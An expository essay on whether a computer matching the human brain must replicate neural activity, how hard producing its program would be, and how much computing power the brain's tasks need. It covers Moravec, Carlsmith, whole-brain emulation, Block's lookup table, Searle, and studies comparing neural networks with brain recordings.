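# Matching the human brain by computer: whether neural activity must be replicated, and how hard the programming would be

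## The argument and the terms it uses

Matching the human brain by computer means building a machine that performs the brain's cognitive tasks as well as a person does. In 1950, Alan Turing said that the problem was mainly one of programming. Later writers gave more attention to hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the processing power and memory a machine would need and predicted that cheap computers would have both in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith stated the basic objection to forecasts based on hardware alone, which is that a computer also needs software, and the right software might be very hard to create.

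Pressed as far as it will go, that objection becomes an argument in three steps.

1. Doing what the brain does takes computing power on the brain's scale.
2. Computing power does nothing by itself. The machine also needs a program.
3. The program has to capture what the brain does, so producing it is as hard as reproducing the whole brain.

If all three steps hold, getting a big enough computer is the easy part of matching the human brain. But a person can reject any one of them and still accept the other two.

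### Who rejects what

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, apparently saw no need for great computing power, though the evidence comes from Moravec, who disagreed with him. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged Moravec to explain why AI researchers had worked for so long on small machines. Moravec replied that the main reason was lack of money, but that McCarthy and others had also thought big machines unnecessary and had taught generations of students to think so too.

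Chess gives the McCarthy view some support, at least for a single task. By the measure in Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, chess machines reached world-champion strength with about one thirtieth of a human brain's processing power. Moravec argued that the estimate for the whole brain could still stand, because Garry Kasparov, the champion, plausibly applied only about a thirtieth of his brain's capacity to chess. Chess cannot settle the matter, because the claim concerns everything the brain does and the brain may be bad at chess.

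Carlsmith gives a more general reason for doubt by comparing the problem to building a brick bridge when only one bridge exists to study. Counting that bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but not the minimum needed. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's study, expected some tasks to be exceptions, where the brain uses most of its resources and works close to the best possible efficiency. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

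Moravec argued that writing the programs AI needs is not a separate obstacle from getting enough computer power. On this view, AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster machines, and computer power is "the pacing factor for AI". He reasoned that biological evolution had arrived at intelligence through a limited number of trials, no more than about 10¹⁸ lives, so a feasible amount of engineering trial and error ought to get there as well. Hanson objected that Moravec's examples (chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting) came from fields that many researchers had avoided because processor speed limited them. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, where faster hardware gives no particular reason to expect progress. Moravec partly agreed, conceding that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers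 were given an enormous computer overnight.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the same exchange, guessed that an affordable machine of 1998, fitted with reprogrammable chips, could already have the power for human-level AI, leaving "merely" a small matter of programming. Either his guess about the hardware was badly off or the programming was not a small matter.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier went further in the opposite direction from Moravec. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, he attacked the belief that cheaper and faster hardware also speeds up qualitative progress. He wrote that programs tend to grow slower and more bloated as processors improve, although speech recognition and translation had got better. He asked whether software is unwieldy because people make mistakes or because of something intrinsic to software, in which case more hardware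 will not solve the problem.

The claim that producing the program is as hard as reproducing the brain has the most opponents. Moravec denied that the program must work as the brain does, writing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". People who train AI systems deny that human beings have to work out the program's contents. Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation, data and other resources into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. A program could then be as large and intricate as the argument supposes without its makers having to understand it in corresponding detail.

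### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre called the axon carries the neuron's own signal away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon.

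The axon's endings form synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making it more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the strength of the synapse. This strength changes with the past activity of the two neurons, among other things, and these changes are one way a brain learns.

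*The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review article, gives the usual count of 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) traced the total to a study of four male brains, which support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group, Roberto Lent's, used the same technique on five female brains and counted 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. Lent (2025) still defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The dispute hardly matters for estimating how powerful a computer would need to be, because it concerns a factor of less than two, while the other basic quantities are uncertain by a factor of ten.

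One of those quantities is the number of synapses, which most estimates that Carlsmith found put at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ (100 trillion to a quadrillion). Another is the average firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, mostly because spikes use energy. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

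The brain uses signals other than spikes. Some chemicals diffuse widely and alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours, and the brain's non-neuronal cells, about as numerous as its neurons, may do more than maintenance. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this a machine would have to include.

### Computing power and memory

The usual measure of computing power in discussions of the brain is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs each second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal-type numbers. Nvidia's V100, a chip that sold for roughly $10,000 in 2020, performs about 10¹⁴ per second. Someone who uses this unit for the brain need only assume that enough arithmetic could do the neurons' job, not that neurons do arithmetic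 themselves.

Memory is a separate requirement. A machine has to store its numbers and get them to the processor in time, or the processor sits idle. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper in 1998, allowed one byte for each synapse, which gives a brain around 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. Other models need far more. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, said he had no room to store its synaptic strengths, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

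Moving data can be as much of a problem as storing it. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long waiting for data from each other that the machine never delivered more than about 40 million useful instructions a second, twice what his desktop computer could do. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, identify memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain, ahead of raw processing power. A figure in FLOP/s is therefore an adequate measure of what a machine needs only if memory and communication keep up, as Carlsmith explicitly assumes.

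### Programs, written and trained

A program is the set of instructions and stored numbers that determines what a computer does. It is distinct from the machine that runs it, so the same laptop can play chess or prepare a payroll. Brains have no such clean division, because a brain's wiring both does the processing and holds what the brain has learned. A person who wants the brain's "program" therefore cannot copy it as they would a file.

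Carlsmith uses "software" to include trained models as well as hand-coded programs, and this broader sense is the right one here. A trained system also needs a program to run, but most of that program consists of weights, adjustable numbers that an automatic procedure has set. Whether people or a procedure chose the numbers doesn't affect the claim that hardware needs software, but it greatly affects the claim about how hard the software is to produce.

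### One digit, three ways

The three ways to get the program are copying it from a brain, writing it by hand, and training it. Recognizing handwritten digits is a small task that shows how they differ. The machine receives a scanned image of a digit as 784 numbers, one for the darkness of each dot in a grid 28 dots wide and 28 high, and has to answer with a digit from 0 to 9.

To copy the ability, researchers would record the activity of the neurons a person uses to read digits, map how those neurons connect, and build a computer model that reproduces the activity. Then they would convert the image into the signals the eye would send, feed those to the model, and read the answer from its output. They would not need to know how people recognise a 7, but they would need an enormous number of measurements, which nobody has made for a human brain.

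Writing the program requires an explicit account of what counts as a 7, but no brain measurements. A programmer might begin by counting closed loops. An 8 has two, while 0, 6 and 9 have one each, and the position of the loop separates the 6 from the 9. Most other digits have none. But some people close the top of a 4, add a curl at the foot of a 2, or leave a gap in a 0 written quickly. Each of these exceptions needs another rule, and the new rules interfere with the old ones.

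A very simple trained system gives every dot ten weights, one for each possible answer. If xⱼ is the darkness of dot j, the score for digit k is

sₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼxⱼ

where wₖⱼ is the weight that connects dot j to digit k and bₖ is one extra adjustable number per digit. The system answers with the digit that has the highest score. That makes 7,850 adjustable numbers, and nobody chooses their final values. They all start at zero. The builders show the system images with the correct answers attached, and after each image a learning algorithm changes every weight by

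η(tₖ − pₖ)xⱼ

where tₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, pₖ is the system's current confidence in digit k (the scores converted into probabilities), and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the image is a 3 and the system leans towards 8, the weights from the inked dots to 3 go up and the weights from the same dots to 8 go down. The rule is one line long. After many images the weights hold a crude template of each digit. A system this simple still misreads plenty of them, and better ones put further layers of weights between the dots and the answer.

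Training is this process of adjustment, and it takes far more computation than running the system, which means using the finished weights to answer. Reading one digit takes 7,840 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 16,000 FLOP. A training step takes about twice that, since the system has to answer and then adjust. With 60,000 example images, each shown ten times, training takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, more than a million times as many as reading a single digit. For ResNet-152, a network that classifies photographs, the ratio is about a billion. Carlsmith cites 2018 figures of about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image and about 10¹⁹ to train the network. A computer powerful enough to run a brain-like system may therefore be far too slow to train one in a reasonable time.

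The builders of the digit reader still had to collect the images, label them with the right answers, and decide that weighted sums were a sensible form for the program, though they did not have to describe any digit. Those who accept the old argument and those who think training has answered it disagree mainly about whether this remaining work stays small when the task grows from reading digits to doing everything a brain does.

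An estimate of the whole job has to begin with whether the computer must perform the brain's tasks or replicate its neural activity, because the other figures depend on that choice. The estimates in Carlsmith's survey for emulating a brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Once the target is fixed, we can ask how much computing power it needs and how long the program would be, and then what it would take to copy, write or train a program of that length. Training needs the closest examination because its critics hold that it only moves the work elsewhere, or that it cannot succeed at all.

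## What the machine has to match

A machine could match the brain in any of five senses, from loosest to strictest: do the brain's tasks as well as a person, respond as a person would, reach its responses by the same algorithm, reproduce the activity of the neurons, or reproduce one particular person's brain. The old argument's last step, that producing the program is as hard as reproducing the brain, is true by definition if the target is a particular brain. If the target is only to do the tasks, it still has to be shown that no easier program could do them.

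### Doing the tasks, or behaving like a person

The loosest target is task equivalence, where the machine performs the same tasks as well as a human brain, by any internal means. Carlsmith treats a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and taking up to a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average peer reviewer. To test a machine, examiners could give it and a group of people the same new problems, and have judges mark the answers without knowing which were the machine's. The machine succeeds if its marks are as good as the people's.

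No test can cover everything a brain does, so a machine could do well on the tasks tested and badly on others. Carlsmith makes the target a little more manageable by asking a machine to do what a generic human brain can do, rather than match the best person at each task. For tasks that need a body, he counts only the brain's share of the work.

Matching a person's input-output behaviour is harder, because the machine must also reproduce people's mistakes. If someone asks for 17 × 24, a machine built for task equivalence should answer 408, but one built to behave like a person should take a few seconds and sometimes make the kinds of mistakes people make. Psychologists could test this by running the machine through their standard experiments and comparing its errors and response times with people's.

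Turing's test of 1950 is a rough version of the same idea. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block objected in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the result depends too much on the judge. A sharp judge might fail an intelligent machine because it sounds like a machine, and a gullible one might pass a program with no intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room before talking to his imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that looked for words such as "father" and answered with stock questions.

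### Using the same algorithm

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which someone can understand a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves and the reason for solving it. The algorithmic level is how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level is how physical parts carry out those steps. A child can find 17 × 24 by long multiplication or by repeatedly adding 24, two algorithms for the same problem. A computer chip that does long multiplication uses the same algorithm as a child who does, but a different implementation.

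Task equivalence concerns only the computational level. A machine that has to use the brain's algorithm must also go through the same intermediate steps, so a tester needs evidence of those steps, such as response times. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the larger the angle between two drawn objects, the longer people take to decide whether they are the same, which suggests that people mentally rotate one of them. A program that gave the right answers equally fast at every angle would be using a different method.

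Recordings from inside the system can be surprisingly hard to interpret, though they ought to be better evidence. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), who applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and manipulate every part of it. Their analyses found structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information, which engineers already fully understood.

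It is also unclear what counts as doing a task the way the brain does it. Carlsmith asks what it would take to play the video game *Donkey Kong* "the way" a 6502 chip does. A programmer could reproduce every transistor, only the logic gates, only the circuits that add numbers, or only the overall layout of the processor, and each of these describes how the chip does it. A brain presents the same choice, and Carlsmith had not heard a satisfying criterion for making it. For example, a program might divide the work between two hemispheres as the brain does but do everything inside each hemisphere as efficiently as possible, and it is not obvious whether that program would be running the brain's algorithm. The grant-maker Nick Beckstead suggested a stricter rule, which requires every state of the program to correspond to a state of the brain and the changes between states to correspond as well.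 Carlsmith thought something like this might work, but worried that the answer would still depend on which operations someone chose to treat as basic.

### Reproducing neural activity, or one person's brain

A brain emulation has to get the internal activity right as well as the behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish it from a simulation, which mimics only the outward results. They write the brain's state at time t as x(t) and describe its behaviour with two rules:

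x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Here, I is the input, f is the rule that turns each state into the next, and g is the rule that turns a state into an output. A model with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f when the model's states are paired one-to-one with the brain's.

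A computer model of a brain cannot be expected to match every spike indefinitely. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so any small error in the starting state eventually grows into a completely different pattern of activity. But brains are noisy and keep working anyway. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then produce activity that the original brain might have produced.

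To test a model against this standard, researchers can compare its predictions with recordings they did not use to build it. They can also stimulate or silence particular neurons and check whether the model reacts as the tissue does, which is one way to validate emulations of small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still has no standard criteria for judging emulations.

Choosing the level of detail is harder here than it was for algorithms, because a wrong choice can make the model fail. Sandberg and Bostrom's answer relies on scale separation, which means that large-scale events do not depend on details at a much smaller scale. A programmer emulating an old computer, for example, can track its bits and ignore its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small eddies change the large ones. If the brain has scale separation at the synapse, a simple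 rule can replace the synapse's chemistry. Whole-brain emulation is infeasible if there is no separation at any workable scale. At a 2007 workshop held by Sandberg and Bostrom's institute, most people guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals in different parts of each cell.

Scanning a brain in more detail will not settle this by itself, because even a perfect image of a synapse does not show the rule it follows. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Koene, who had attended the workshop, complained that its white paper dealt almost entirely with acquiring data about structure. It left out system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from how it responds.

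The strictest target is one particular person's brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom list success criteria that build up to it. A functional brain emulation produces basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. A species-generic emulation has the full range of human behaviour and can learn what humans can learn, but it need not match any particular person. An individual emulation matches the original brain's activity more closely than any other brain does, and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. In what they call a personalized Turing test, outsiders who know the person would try to tell whether answers came from the person or the emulation.

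Acquaintances might fail to detect a good imitation, though. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. If a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a test for this target has to cover more than the data the builders used.

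Near the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's list of criteria is "social role-fit" emulation, which means that the emulation can fill a human role, for instance by performing all the tasks of some job. They placed it above the neural criteria because they were planning to reach it by emulating the brain. But a machine could do a job without copying any neurons, so it could meet this criterion and fail every one below it.

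The word "equivalent" tends to hide these differences. In a variant of his bridge comparison, Carlsmith supposes that the old bridge is made of steel and asks how many bricks would be equivalent to it. Someone who asks how much computing power is equivalent to the brain might mean the power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, by a method that resembles the brain's, or by a program that some specified process of engineering or training could find. Others mean a looser comparison with the operations that an ordinary computer performs. Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough for the tasks, without requiring that the program can be found. The old argument does require this, and a small, efficient program that thinks as well as a person may exist without anyone having a practical way to discover it.

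### One function, many mechanisms

The best-known argument that a machine need not copy neurons comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s that a mental state such as pain is not any single physical state of the brain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses plausibly all feel pain, yet their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were a particular physical and chemical state, all of them would have to share it, as would any other creature that could feel pain. Putnam thought it far more likely that they share a functional state, one that plays the same part in connecting injury, other mental states and behaviour. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different physical states can realise the same mental state.

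Block imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists from the two planets then find that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms from human ones. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide because of this that the Martians were not intelligent.

Task equivalence requires a weaker assumption than Putnam's claim. We don't need a theory of mind to see that a calculator and a child can both multiply. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise say that only their criteria for subjective experience require multiple realisability, and that an emulation could fill a social role even if no strong metaphysical assumption were true.

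How much freedom this gives an engineer depends on how finely the function is described. Springs, pendulums and quartz can all run a clock that only has to tell the time, but most of the alternatives no longer work if the clock also has to stop when laid on its side. Octopus pain and human pain may also be less alike than the argument assumes. A machine that has to reproduce a person's every error, delay and reaction to alcohol has far fewer possible mechanisms than one that only has to do arithmetic correctly, and any that exist may still be hard to find.

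### The lookup table

Block took the freedom to choose a mechanism to its limit by imagining a machine that does almost no processing, an idea McCarthy had mentioned in passing in 1956. The number of conversations two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations as a branching tree. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply stored there.

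This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge might say in an hour-long test, and a longer table would handle a longer test. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because somebody on the team thought of every joke it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant but don't show that he can play. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, even though many different things could produce it.

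A critic might say that by this reasoning no computer could be intelligent, since people program all of them. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child, not the parents. He admits he cannot say exactly what richness of processing his table lacks.

The table could never be built, because by a rough calculation it would need far more branches than the universe has atoms. Suppose an hour's conversation has 20,000 characters and the judge types half of them. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit per letter. The judge's half could then go about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰⁰, different ways, and the tree needs a branch for each. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Carlsmith's assumption that memory keeps up does not cover such a table,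 since he rules out unrealistically abundant memory and gives a giant lookup table as his example. Any real machine that passes such a test must therefore work out most of its replies from something vastly smaller than a list of them. It needs a real program, though Block's example does not settle whether that program has to resemble a brain's.

### Searle's objection and the question of consciousness

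John Searle's objection, published in 1980, applies to programs of every kind. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle knows no Chinese, and he argued that a computer running the same rules would not understand it either. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

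Searle thought the objection also applied to a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running the program by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and thought this would reproduce the formal pattern of the firing without the brain's power to cause understanding. In his view, simulating a process is not the same as having it, just as nobody gets wet in a simulated rainstorm. His opponents point out that a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. They disagree with Searle about whether simulated thinking would also be real thinking.

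Consciousness is therefore a separate question from performance. Searle grants that the room gives perfect answers, so even if he is right, a machine could do all of a person's work. Carlsmith excludes consciousness, moral status and personal identity from what he means by performing a task. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", which requires subjective experience, and "personal identity emulation", which requires the original person to survive in the copy, but set both aside. MIRI's interviewer asked Koene about the social-role criterion for the same reason. People who want to survive as uploads, or who worry about harming a machine, have to consider consciousness, but it can be left out when asking how hard it would be to build a machine that does what people can do.

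### Whether trained networks come to resemble the brain anyway

Many mechanisms may be able to do the brain's tasks, but training may still keep producing the one the brain uses. If so, doing the tasks and reproducing neural activity would be less different than they seem. Neuroscientists have looked for this resemblance by comparing the activity inside artificial networks with recordings from brains.

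The usual method starts by showing the same pictures to a network and to a person or monkey. The brain data may come from electrodes, which pick up individual neurons or small groups of them, or from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. The researchers then take the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network produces for each picture, and look for a weighted sum of them that predicts the response of each neuron or voxel. If z is the list of activations for a picture, the prediction is

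ŷ = w·z + b

and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α‖w‖²

where y is the measured response and the sum runs over the pictures used for fitting. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a formula with thousands of weights could fit the noise in a few thousand measurements perfectly and predict nothing new. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes the procedure with fMRI data from people and single-neuron data from macaques, choosing among 21 values of α for every voxel or neuron.

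Researchers then test the model on pictures left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, corrected for noise. A brain responds slightly differently each time it sees the same picture, so even a perfect model's raw correlation has an upper limit, called the noise ceiling. If the raw correlation is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.8.

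Another method, representational similarity analysis, fits no weights. It measures how similar the brain's activity is for each pair of pictures, does the same for the network, and correlates the two sets of results. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) uses this method because each participant responded to too few items for a meaningful regression.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues studied neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict the activity of those neurons better, although they had been trained to recognise objects and not on brain data. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading and listening to language. Models that were better at predicting the next word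 also predicted the recordings more accurately, and the best came close to the noise ceiling on some datasets. But some untrained networks with random weights also did fairly well.

Critics doubted that the scores meant as much as they seemed to. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2022) argued that a network can predict brain responses without using the features that the brain uses. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape, texture and background are correlated, so a network that relies on texture may predict neurons that respond to shape. To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to change one feature and hold the others constant. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned whether we learn anything about the brain from higher regression scores. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) cite both groups for the complaint that researchers usually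 base claims of brain-likeness on correlations and rarely put them to a rigorous causal test.

Höfling and colleagues compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. For comparison, they measured how well one person's brain activity predicted another's. On the regression score, the best models predicted brain activity at least as well as another person's recordings did in almost every visual region. This is a little less remarkable than it sounds, because the other person's recordings contain noise of their own. The top models had little in common. One had learned to predict missing parts of videos, others to match pictures with captions, and another to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene. For most regions, several models had average scores within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the best one, so the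 scores did not establish which was best.

The group then tried a more demanding comparison. Activity in one visual region resembles activity in some regions more than in others, and this profile of similarities varies little from person to person. If a network layer corresponds to a region, it should have the same profile of similarities to the other regions. Using representational similarity, Höfling and colleagues found that even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce these profiles, and that models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test differed sharply on this one. They concluded that a network can predict brain activity well without being a good model of how the brain computes. *Do Language Models Align with Brains? Prediction Scores Are Not Enough* (2026) raises the same issue for language.

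More training does not close the gap. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared over 600 vision models with eight sets of recordings from people and macaques. They fitted the scores with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α

where S is the score and X is the computation used in training, the number of training examples, or the number of parameters. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the data, and this α has nothing to do with the penalty in the regression. As X grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the score levels off at E. It levelled off on every dataset, and sooner for extra parameters than for extra training data.

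The same study gives some support to the idea that different networks end up similar. With little training, a network's design mattered a great deal. CORnet-S, whose design borrows from the brain's visual system, scored well almost from the start, while vision transformers, a more general design, lagged. With more training the differences shrank, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. But similar scores don't establish that networks work in the same way, as Höfling and colleagues' models with tied scores showed.

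More data from brains did raise the scores. When Gokce and colleagues trained networks on neural recordings as well as pictures, the match improved moderately on most datasets, with no sign of levelling off at the amounts available. On one noisy set of EEG recordings, taken from electrodes on the scalp, the extra training made the match slightly worse. The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the weighted sums, and those gains grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The same network's score therefore depends partly on how much brain data the testers had.

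A high score shows that a simple formula can use a network's activations to predict much of the brain's response to the pictures or sentences tested, which it could not do with a random list of numbers. It does not show that the network goes through the brain's steps, that its parts correspond to neurons, or that it would react as the brain does if someone silenced some of them. An fMRI score is even weaker evidence of these things, because each measurement combines the activity of thousands of neurons and blurs their spikes.

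If good performance forced a network to become brain-like, making it less brain-like should damage its performance. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports a direct test with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers tuned one version to preserve its match with fMRI recordings and another to lose it, using a method designed to keep both equally good at language modelling, which for BERT means predicting missing words. With recordings made while people read *Harry Potter*, the match in language regions fell significantly for six participants, while language modelling ability did not differ significantly. The less brain-like version did substantially worse on other language tasks, so whatever BERT shares with the brain seems to help it use language. But a match of this kind means only that the activations carry some of the same information as the recordings.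 Tuning that removes the match may also remove information about language that any competent system would need. The result therefore links performance to shared information. For the argument's third step to hold for task equivalence, someone still has to show that the program must be as hard to produce as a brain.

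## How much computing power the task needs

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power would be enough for the brain's tasks, given the right program. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, and scales up from the computation those machines use. The limit method calculates the most computation the brain's energy supply could support, and the communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that the tasks need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times as much, at under 10 per cent. These probabilities are his own judgements, and he warned that the experts he happened to consult may have leaned towards low numbers.

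### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method assumes that an event inside a cell matters to the brain's tasks only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that got every cell's signals right could leave out the rest of the chemistry. For the signals that pass through synapses, the cost is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The low estimate is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high estimate is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

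The last factor is the hardest to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The neuroscientist Christof Koch put the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 or 7 bits, so Carlsmith guesses that the addition could use 8-bit numbers instead of the 32-bit numbers in an ordinary FLOP. But at a real synapse the effect of a spike rises and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that alone. Synapses are also unreliable, and many spikes release no chemical. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers these complications with some margin.

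Most earlier estimates multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. They range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates, some as high as 100 spikes a second. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, since a flaw in the shared method would make all of them wrong.

The result of the multiplication depends especially heavily on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With millisecond steps, a whole brain would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, each requiring at least one FLOP. This raises the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, although the biology is the same.

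Learning also takes computation, because synapses change strength. A classic rule, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The methods that train artificial networks roughly double the computation needed to run them. Slower changes should add little. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small bumps that carry synapses appear or disappear in two weeks. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which doesn't change his overall range, but he counts this among his largest uncertainties. Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also be adjusting its ion channels, pores that let charged particles through the membrane and far outnumber synapses.

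Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals to add little to the computing power needed, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. By one estimate, a neuron must fire several hundred times to release a single packet of neuropeptides, large signalling molecules that drift between cells.

### Deciding when to fire

A simulation also has to compute whether each neuron fires in response to its inputs. This takes about as much computing power as the synapses do, even though the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. A simulation usually checks every neuron at every time step, perhaps 1,000 times a second, but it has to compute a synapse's effect only when a neuron fires, which the average neuron does at most about once a second.

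Carlsmith compared several models of a neuron, assuming 10¹¹ neurons in the brain:

| Model of a neuron | Cost of one neuron | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 FLOP per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP per millisecond | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 FLOP per 0.1 millisecond | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Detailed model with a full tree of dendrites | about 10¹⁰ FLOP per millisecond | about 10²⁴ FLOP/s |

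The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model uses differential equations to follow the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane. Izhikevich's model replaces these with two equations chosen to produce the same patterns of spikes. Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks don't require a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, so his range for firing decisions is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The figure for the detailed model is a very loose guess.

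Simple models have had some success at predicting real spikes. One test on neurons in a dish used a model that fires when its voltage crosses a moving threshold. It predicted about 60 per cent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, and 82 per cent of those of another type. Even a perfect model would score below 100 per cent because neurons are noisy. But experiments like this inject current into the cell body and bypass the dendrites, where a simple model would be most likely to fail.

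### How complicated one neuron is

Dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a branch can produce its own spikes.

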